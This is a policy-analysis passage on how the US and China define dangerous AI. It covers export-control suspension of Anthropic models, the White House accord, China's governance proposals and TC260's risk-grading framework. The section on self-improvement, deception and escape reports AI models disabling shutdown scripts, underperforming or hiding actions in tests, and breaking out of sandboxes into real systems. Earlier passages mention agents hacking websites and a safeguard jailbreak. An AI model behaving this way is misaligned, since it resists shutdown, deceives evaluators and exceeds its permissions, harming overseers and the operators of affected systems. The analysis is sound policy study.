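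Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's other models remained available. The law firm calls the letter the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Commerce ended the controls on 30 June.

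The letter did not violate the June order. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and a separate clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, including export controls. Still, companies that had just read that participation would be voluntary now knew the government could stop their foreign sales within a day.

According to Anthropic's account, which Greenberg Traurig summarizes, the government acted because officials were concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Congressional Research Service describes the case differently, as the suspension of a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities.

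The two readings imply different thresholds. If the ability to find vulnerabilities was enough, the government has a low threshold that many later models will cross. If the broken safeguard was decisive, the government accepts the ability as long as ordinary users cannot access it. That would depart from Biden's definition, which applied regardless of safeguards. Anthropic's account supports the second reading, but the company had an obvious interest in presenting the problem as small.

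The letter is the most legally forceful action the federal government has taken against a model because of what it could do. But it is very weak as a definition because it named one company's products instead of a property that other models might share. A competitor with an equally capable model and no safeguards would have needed no license until it received its own letter.

### A threshold that nobody outside can read

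The administration had finished the voluntary framework by early August, and on 4 August it discussed the result at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration kept the document private, which displeased smaller AI companies. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but it was still secret more than a month later. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether companies that follow it may still share models with foreign governments. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in his title.

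*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes the most developed case for publication. De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but points out that the process had no published criteria or fixed timetable in its first two months. In that time, Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. In her view, companies complied because they expected resistance to be worse for them.

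De Mooy's remedy comes from older export controls. For decades the government published the technical limits that brought a product under control, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could measure its key and know whether it exceeded the limit. For AI, De Mooy would have the government publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test itself secret. This is plausible but harder than it was for encryption, because a published level of hacking ability means little unless developers also know roughly how difficult the test is.

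A commentary in Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, or at least treats it as less alarming. It argues that the government has little to hide because there is no reliable way yet to certify an AI model as safe. The framework's practical benefit is early notice of what new models can do. That information is useful for both attack and defense, and any government would prefer to keep it to itself. If so, the NSA's threshold may work more like an intelligence requirement than a safety standard. It would identify which models the government wants to see, without settling whether they are too dangerous to release.

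Semafor also cites a Politico report that the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost AI software. This would partly undo the main advantage of a capability threshold. A low-cost model that in 2027 matched this year's best hacking performance would be just as useful to a criminal, but it might never reach the testers. The framework also would not cover an equally capable Chinese model, even if Americans could download it.

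Secrecy also hinders diplomacy, because China cannot accept or reject a threshold it has not seen. Before proposing one to Beijing, the United States would have to declassify its own threshold or write a separate one.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

During the summer, the debate shifted to AI agents. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other companies then reported similar incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

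Companies that sign the accord agree to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
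- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

"Alignment" here means that a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Alignment and the clause on unintended hacking together bring back something close to the third danger in Biden's definition. The clause is broader in one respect, since it does not require deception, so an agent that openly broke into a server would violate it. But it covers only access to technical systems, and the accord does not use the phrase "loss of control" in these commitments.

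The accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", but the commitments don't define that term by any size, score or list. They also don't specify when a company must stop. If an outside evaluator found that a model could design a new chemical weapon, the company's promise would be to ensure that somebody fixed the problem, but the company could decide whether that meant delaying the release or adding a filter. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also establishes no common government auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore keep their promises while using tests of very different difficulty.

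Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a change of direction. In June the president ordered a system for government scrutiny, and in September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing". Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), written before the accord, interpreted the June directives as a sign of growing caution. Both descriptions can be right, because the accord did not repeal the June order. Government testers still look for hacking ability, while the companies have taken on biology, chemistry and the behavior of their own agents. The signatories also left open the possibility of regulation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops.

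### Definitions still to come

According to the White House, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 on the day of the accord, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). But the president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt. If that definition required some level of ability, "super intelligence" could become a kind of threshold. The order does not call for such a requirement, and it does not require the White House to publish the proposal.

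Trump made a second assignment, relevant to incident triggers, on 4 October, when he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also examine how companies and agencies report AI breaches, hacks and other incidents.

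Congress has several proposals before it. The Congressional Research Service cites H.R. 6356, a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* defines AI broadly enough to include any software that learns from data and improves, so the definition does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. De Mooy mentions another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. The White House's own legislative plan has not been enacted either, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

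Numerical thresholds remain in state law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its strictest requirements only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Biden's threshold therefore still has legal effect for the largest American developers, but it is no longer a federal position toward Beijing.

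### What Trump and his officials have said about global rules

Opposition to international regulation of AI predates the 2026 summits. In November 2025 Dawn reported that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. The statements of autumn 2026 are more varied:

- **September:** In a telephone call played to a conference in Los Angeles, Trump promised that AI would not take over the world and called the whole idea "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.
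- **22 September:** At the UN General Assembly, Trump suggested the name "super intelligence" because "artificial" can make something sound unreal, as Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) recounts.
- **23 September:** His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.
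- **24 September:** Before meeting Xi, Trump expected no moves toward guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and adding, "That is China's position also."
- **Early November:** Trump told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on safeguards, as Financial Express reports. He opposed regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position", and claimed that "China has no guardrails".
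- **19 November:** At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

Trump's November statements are compatible. He talked about guardrails in connection with Democrats in Congress, which suggests he meant American law, whereas at APEC he was speaking about rules made by many states. His 24 September remark about leaving AI "exactly where it is" conflicts with welcoming guardrails, unless he was thinking only of the talks with Xi. Even then, the remark was soon out of date, because the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents during that visit.

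The "hoax" remark seems to conflict with his later warning about "bad elements" and with the June order he signed, which refers to "new national security considerations". The three could be consistent if by "hoax" he meant the idea of machines seizing power, and by "bad elements" he meant hackers and other criminals. That reading became less plausible on 29 September, when he signed an accord about models that hack on their own.

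His claim about China is wrong as a description of Chinese law, since the Interim Measures bind companies there. He may have been complaining that Chinese rules do not slow the most advanced developers, but he did not explain the claim.

News outlets differ on the exact wording of Trump's APEC remark. Korea JoongAng Daily and Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quote him as opposing anything "to control or stifle" AI, while Daily Sabah has "control and stifle". Read literally, "or" would mean he rejected every control, including the "internal controls" in his own accord, while "and" would mean he rejected only controls that hold the technology back. Because he was speaking, the exact wording is too weak a basis for either reading.

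The firmest American position is opposition to new global institutions, because it appears in written documents such as the Action Plan as well as in speeches. This opposition does not extend to every international agreement about AI. On 15 November, four days before the APEC speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Asianet Newsable describes as a framework for protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. China did not sign it.

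## What do China's international proposals say about dangerous AI?

China has been proposing new international institutions for AI since 2023, while the Trump administration opposes them. China's proposals appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Both documents recommend testing AI systems and sorting them by risk. Neither sets a threshold, whether as a number, a named dangerous capability or an event that would require anyone to act. Large parts of both concern every country's right to develop AI, and this priority shapes which safety measures China is willing to accept.

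### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a conference for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. Five days later, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang (2023), asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. Circulation made the text available to every member state but did not require any of them to adopt it.

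The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers risk levels, testing and human control in a single paragraph. It proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and "tiered and category-based management". The paragraph does not specify how many risk levels there are, what would put a system in the highest one, who would run the tests or what would happen after a bad result.

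It is also unclear whether test results would set a model's risk level, or whether officials would assign the level first and use it to decide what to test. Under the first reading, a model that performed well at hacking would move into a higher level, and the system would resemble a capability threshold. Under the second, officials would grade each use and test only the risky ones. In the earlier example of one language model with two uses, they would test the version that runs a water company's pumps but not the hotel chatbot. The phrase "based on AI risk levels" fits the second reading slightly better.

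In the same paragraph, the Initiative calls on "R&D entities", meaning companies and laboratories, to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The word "always" makes the control requirement closer to a ban than a threshold. But the Initiative does not describe what losing control would look like, so an agent that ignored one instruction to stop would break the rule, as would one that copied itself to a thousand servers. Biden's order, signed twelve days later, covered only the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation, which is narrower but easier to test for.

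The Initiative addresses emergencies only by expressing hope that risk grading will allow "rapid and effective response". It does not propose an alert system or a duty to warn other governments.

The Initiative is more specific about who might misuse AI than about which AI capabilities are dangerous. It calls on countries to prevent misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups", but it does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. This clause would cover a terrorist who used a simple chatbot to write recruitment leaflets as clearly as one who used an advanced model to design a pathogen. The Initiative also calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

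China's proposals give more detail on political dangers. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and "social order". The Trump administration's list of the most serious AI risks includes nothing equivalent. A shared list would therefore have to omit these dangers or describe them in wording that Washington did not regard as endorsing censorship.

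### What the Action Plan of July 2025 adds

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan formally comes from the World AI Conference, which China hosts annually. Only the tenth of the plan's thirteen points is mainly about safety.

| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
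|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | "Tiered and category-based management" | "Explore categorized and tiered management approaches" |
| Testing | A system based on risk levels | A "risk testing and evaluation system", regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and platforms for recognizing other countries' assessments |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | A general aim of "safety and controllability" |
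| Emergency response | "Rapid and effective response" | Information sharing and emergency response for "safety risks and threats" |
| Misuse | Names terrorists, extremists and criminal groups | Refers to "misuse and abuse" without naming any group |
| Military AI | Asks for prudence and responsibility | Not mentioned |
| Number, named capability or trigger | None | None |

The Action Plan's most important addition for thresholds is its proposal for information sharing and emergency response. The 2023 text was mainly about the properties of AI systems, whereas this proposal is about events. Putting it into practice would require criteria for which incidents qualify, and the Action Plan doesn't include any. If an American company's agent stole files from a hospital in Chongqing, China could cite the plan to support a request for information, but the plan doesn't specify which governments should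 be told about such incidents or how quickly.

Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The countries would have to agree on what to test and probably on what counts as passing, so a working platform could produce something very close to a shared capability threshold. But the proposal appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, alongside joint laboratories and training programs, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept CAISI's test results or expects Washington to accept Chinese ones.

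In other respects the Action Plan is vaguer than the Initiative. China proposed risk grading in 2023 but only proposed to "explore" it in 2025. The Action Plan also omits the promise of permanent human control, although this probably does not reflect a change of policy, since Xi used nearly the same words again a year later. China may have left out the more demanding phrases because the Action Plan was a conference text meant for many governments.

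The Action Plan uses the word "thresholds" once, in a call to "lower the thresholds of technological innovation and application". Here it means obstacles that keep people from using AI, not levels of dangerous capability. The same point supports the free movement of "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some resources are too sensitive to share, but the plan doesn't identify them. The US AI Diffusion rule, abandoned by then, had drawn a line between sensitive and non-sensitive resources for private model weights.

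### Equal rights, the UN and technological monopolies

The Initiative calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text does not name the United States, but US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China fit the description.

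The Action Plan is milder than the Initiative. It mentions removing "technology barriers" and helping the Global South (developing countries), but not monopolies or exclusive groups. It gives more detail on the United Nations, which it calls the "main channel", and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. When the UN launched the dialogue that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the two bodies a significant step forward. The Initiative had gone further in one respect, by supporting UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

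These clauses affect which thresholds China could accept without contradicting itself, and much depends on which rules apply once a model exceeds the threshold. Nothing in the Chinese texts conflicts with requiring developers to report to their own government, as Biden's order did. But China could attack an export license requirement, like the one in the Diffusion rule, as a barrier to other countries' development.

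A rule can also apply equally to everyone and still favor one side. If the two governments agreed to ban training any model larger than the largest in existence, and an American company owned that model, the United States would keep its lead. Such an agreement would satisfy the Initiative's demand for "equal rules for all countries", but it would also help preserve the technological monopolies that the Initiative opposes.

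Both Chinese texts promote open-source models, which raises a similar problem. China also has a commercial interest in promoting them. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), users have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times. A threshold that required developers to keep powerful models private would hurt companies whose strategy is to give theirs away. Requiring developers to test such models before publishing them would be easier to reconcile with the two texts, because the Action Plan mentions "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities".

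China's preference for the UN is a weaker constraint. China agreed to a direct dialogue with the United States in May 2026, so it evidently does not believe that every discussion of AI must include all UN members. The preference matters more if Washington and Beijing want other countries to follow a rule the two of them wrote.

Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) on the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body created for international discussions of advanced AI, describes AI safety as a potential policy priority in China, though one that comes after economic growth. Some of the experts whose influence the association has raised appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Their concern does not commit any ministry, but it makes it less likely that the safety language in China's proposals serves only to support a campaign against US export controls.

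### A new organization and Xi's speech of July 2026

China has now created one of the institutions it wanted, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

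Xi announced WAICO's creation the next day and described it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". This suggests that WAICO will focus mainly on access and training rather than on deciding which models are dangerous. It also covers far fewer countries than the UN. Even if its members agreed on a threshold, it would have little effect on the most advanced American models unless the United States joined.

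In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked for laws, technological monitoring, and "early warning and emergency response systems", so that AI is "always under human control". The 2023 Initiative called on developers to keep AI under control, whereas Xi described systems that would normally be a government's job. Neither earlier text called for early warning. A warning system has to react to signs that come before an accident, such as a test result or a near miss, so it would need a lower threshold than one for emergencies.

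Xi immediately added the political condition that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place one country's security above that of others. He did not explain how to distinguish overstretching from legitimate security concerns. If the US government kept a model from Chinese users because the model could find flaws in banking software, American officials would call this a safety measure and Chinese officials could call it overstretching. Xi's wording would not settle who was right.

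In the speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and offered an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. The safety passage has no comparable figures or deadlines. This is partly because training places are easier to count than dangers, but it also shows that China was ready to make commitments on aid that others could check.

Other documents released at the conference had a similar emphasis. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) calls for "the right balance between development and security" and for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources. China's economic planning agency and other departments also issued a plan for international cooperation that includes better data, more access to computing power and support for open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step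 up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### Statements at the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's Washington visit began, the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and "cross-border cooperation mechanisms", according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He repeated the 2023 warning about terrorists and criminal groups. He was more definite than the Initiative on military AI, saying that countries should avoid an arms race and that humans must always keep final decision-making power. He did not say whether that meant, for example, choosing each target or only ordering an operation to begin.

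Fu also presented China's political complaint about exclusive "small circles" as a safety argument. He argued that they divide the world into incompatible systems with different technical standards, and that this division itself endangers global security. The argument is somewhat convincing for testing, because two governments with different standards cannot easily compare results. It is much less convincing against chip controls, since two countries can use identical chips and still disagree about which models are dangerous.

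dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes Fu's criticism of "certain major Powers" that use monopoly to preserve their technological lead. He also wanted technology giants to accept regulation by law and public oversight. Trump's science adviser spoke against new global structures at the same meeting, so the two governments disagreed in public about where rules should come from, but neither proposed a definition of a dangerous model that the other could reject.

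China's position at the UN was much the same two months later. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Fu told the Council that AI and unmanned systems could become "drivers of conflict escalation". He defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and opposed "technological barriers" and "bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

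### The response to calls for slower development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. China's Foreign Ministry responded twice, in quite different tones.

The first answer, on 14 September, sounds dismissive in English. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* interprets this as criticism of calls for a slowdown and likens it to Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax".

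The Global Times translation, "threat narratives", is closer to the Chinese and suggests a narrower meaning. The reporter's question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese progress in AI threatens American national security. Guo may therefore have been rejecting the idea that China is a threat rather than the idea that AI is one.

Guo's second answer supports this reading. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reproduces both exchanges in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). On 15 September, after the daily briefing, Bloomberg asked Guo to elaborate and to explain how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. He replied that the faster AI develops, the more promptly countries must improve their safeguards against *shikong* (失控), the usual Chinese term for loss of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) translates this as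 AI "getting out of control". Guo also mentioned "abuse and misuse" and pointed to version 3.0 of TC260's framework, published the day before.

Guo did not mention biological weapons, although the question did. The ministry published the answer on its website, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), so this was a prepared text and the omission is unlikely to have been a slip. The omission doesn't show that China considers the danger unimportant, since the framework Guo cited may cover it. The answer is fairly good evidence that Beijing treats loss of control as a real problem, but it is not evidence of a Chinese position on biological risk.

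Neither answer commits China to a slowdown or rules one out. Guo said that "no single country or enterprise" could develop effective solutions alone, which suggests that China would not feel bound by a pause that American companies designed. The state-backed newspaper Global Times was harsher in an editorial that Mint quotes, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and arguing that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial expands on the ministry's complaint, but it is not a statement of government policy.

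### Is the language too general to matter?

The commitments in the Initiative and the Action Plan are too indefinite for anyone to break. Neither text specifies whether a developer whose model breaks into thirteen of twenty practice networks, as in the earlier example, should report the result, delay the release or do nothing. Both texts are also proposals, so even a clear instruction would not have been binding, and a government could endorse everything in them about safety without changing its policy.

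China's defenders can argue that general agreement usually comes before definitions. The Initiative recommends a "gradual approach" in which countries assess risks, share good practices and then build a broad consensus. Two examples from outside China give this order some support. The Seoul signatories also left their thresholds for later, and Biden's order described dangerous models in words before NIST had written its testing guidelines, although the order also set interim numerical thresholds.

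Since 2023, China's proposals have become more specific about what governments should build. The 2023 Initiative mentioned a rapid response, the 2025 text added information sharing and emergency response, and in 2026 Xi and Fu added early warning and cross-border mechanisms. The description of the danger has hardly changed. For example, the phrase "under human control" is no easier to test in Xi's 2026 speech than it was in the Initiative.

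A gradual approach also needs a way to reach the next stage, such as a deadline or a body assigned to write definitions. The Initiative has neither, and it calls for decisions by consensus with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A government that preferred vague language could therefore keep that language indefinitely.

Still, the new mechanisms make it harder to stay vague. Officials who run a warning system have to know when to send a warning, so they will need working definitions even if diplomats never agree on any. China could start from TC260's scheme for grading AI risks, which is already more detailed than anything Beijing has proposed abroad.

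## How does China grade AI risk in its own rules and standards?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese text on which AI systems are dangerous. It covers the types of AI risk and how to grade and reduce them. China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative recommended grading risk but did not explain how.

The framework has more official backing than the word "guide" suggests. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw the drafting, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and the drafters included its data and technology center. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the framework to "the Chinese government". The framework is not binding, but it is good evidence of what Chinese regulators worry about.

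### Three factors and five levels

TC260 grades an AI risk by three factors:

- the application scenario, or what people use the system for;
- the level of intelligence, or how capable the system is;
- the application scale, or how widely people use it.

These factors date from version 2.0 of the framework, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The report lists five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, also describes five levels in version 3.0.

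China's risk grading counts capability as the second of three factors. If two hospitals use AI for the same job on the same scale, the one with the more capable system can receive a higher grade. But because the other two factors also count, a high score in a hacking test would not by itself put a model in the top level, as it could under a capability threshold.

TC260 says safety measures should match the grade. Because the framework is guidance, even the top grade creates no duty that a regulator can enforce. The detail is meant to come from national standards and industry rules. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes the standards, the standards shape the rules for each industry, and companies then grade their own systems under those rules.

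Chinese administrative law offers a model for giving the grades legal force. In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, Song Hualin, a law professor at Nankai University, argues that legislation should define the grading system broadly and let government agencies set the detailed criteria. Agencies could then ban high-risk activities or require permits for them. For low-risk activities, they could ask companies only to register or disclose information, and would inspect them less often. Song writes about regulation in general, so the proposal suggests how AI grades might work but does not describe AI companies' existing duties.

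Song also wants rules to state how much weight each factor carries. The principle in TC260's opening chapter names the factors but doesn't weight them, and the weighting can change the grade. Suppose an official scores each factor from one to five. A model of extraordinary ability that ten researchers use to sort old documents might score five for intelligence and one for each of the other two factors. Averaging the scores gives 2.3, close to moderate risk, while grading by the highest score puts the model in the top level.

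### Grading one invented model

Suppose a company in Chengdu builds a model called Heron and sells it to hospitals. Heron can answer questions, plan tasks and order medicines through a hospital's computer system. The table shows how an official might reasonably grade four uses of it.

| Use of Heron | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells visitors when one clinic opens | Errors are a nuisance | Answers questions only | One clinic | Low |
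| Drafts medicine orders that a pharmacist checks | Errors could harm patients | Makes suggestions | One clinic | Moderate |
| Orders medicines without a check | Errors could harm patients | Acts on its own | One clinic | Considerable |
| Orders medicines without a check | Errors could harm patients | Acts on its own | 900 hospitals | Major |

Each row differs from the one above it mainly in one respect. The second use is more dangerous than the first because a wrong order can hurt someone, and the third removes the pharmacist who would have caught the mistake. In the fourth, one fault could disrupt treatment in 900 hospitals on the same morning. An extremely serious grade might require something larger, such as control over a country's emergency medicine reserves.

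In the table, "intelligence" means what the system does in each job. An official who instead graded Heron on everything it can do would give it the same high intelligence score in all four rows, and the visitor service might no longer count as low risk. Officials would need to agree on one definition before two agencies could produce comparable grades.

Under Song's model, the hospital group might need a permit for the fourth use, while the clinic would at most have to register the first. If the company had trained Heron with 10^24 FLOP, one percent of Biden's threshold, it would have been exempt from reporting even in the fourth case.

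Grading by use works less well for abilities that nobody intended the model to have. If Heron could also break into other hospitals' computers, a grade based on its official use would be too low unless somebody had tested it for hacking.

### Self-improvement, deception and escape

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes recursive self-improvement as a trend that has already appeared. It asks whether the speed and direction of AI development could exceed people's ability to predict and control them, and calls for "attention and vigilance". The committee had already warned in a 2019 white paper that autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves. The preface does not specify how much of its own development an AI system must carry out before anyone has to act.

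TC260 is more concrete about models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. It warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization in order to finish a task. A model may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a boxed passage, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of behavior:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
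- Some recognized that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favorable result.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The third description fits the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, although the passage names no company. TC260 concludes that such behavior makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its test results harder to trust. A model that hides its abilities could also receive too low a score for intelligence under TC260's own scheme.

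Chinese officials have publicly warned of the same danger. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments and attack real production systems.

The framework's list of risks is so broad that inclusion does not prove TC260 considers a danger urgent. It also covers biased training data, invented facts and emotional dependence on robots. TC260 even classifies other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The preface is stronger evidence of priority, since TC260 singles out only a few dangers there. An earlier report from a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely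 in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The preface singles out cyberattacks as one of the dangers, and in the main text TC260 divides the problem into three parts. First, AI lets attackers with little skill carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, defenses based on fixed rules cannot keep up with attacks that adapt. Third, an agent with a legitimate task may attack a system on its own initiative, which in severe cases could cause widespread damage without warning.

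TC260 adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities between those with advanced systems and those without. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, makes a similar point about the United States. Outlook India reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese official may therefore regard an American model as dangerous even if it works as its developer intended.

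Beijing has recognized that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, but it has written much less about biological and other such weapons than about hacking and runaway agents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) discusses how version 2.0 treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The preface to version 3.0 does not mention biological weapons, and neither did the Foreign Ministry when Bloomberg asked about them the next day. China's official white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but AI Safety in China notes that it did not address other weapons of this kind or cyber misuse.

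### What TC260 wants developers to do

Version 3.0 has separate guidance for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. Under this guidance, developers should check a model's safety during training, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Checks at that stage matter for the dangers described above because a model can break out of a test environment before any customer uses it. But Zhao points out that the framework does not give independent evaluators a legal right to keep monitoring the training.

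Testing is supposed to continue after training. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described the system to state television, whose report appears in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. Testing methods would change as the technology changed. The White House accord also includes company and outside checks, but not checks by regulators.

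Part of this system does not exist yet. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's technical center, said China still needed routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

An appendix on AI agents comes closer to a threshold. According to OhmyNews's summary, it says each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve every high-risk operation, and the company should cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. Suppose a bank's agent may read accounts freely but needs a manager's approval to transfer more than 50,000 yuan. The need for approval then depends on the action, regardless of how capable the model is. This rule limits the damage from an agent that respects its permissions but offers little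 protection against one that can get around them.

### How the framework changed from 2024 to 2026

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Flaws in AI itself; risks from its use | Adds wider effects, such as lost jobs and pressure on resources | Same three types, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Grading | Mentions grading AI systems | Adds three factors and five levels | Keeps the factors and puts more weight on matching measures to the grade |
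| Growing concern | Basic agreement on AI risks | Abuse of open-source models; loss of control | Agents that act on their own and break into real systems |

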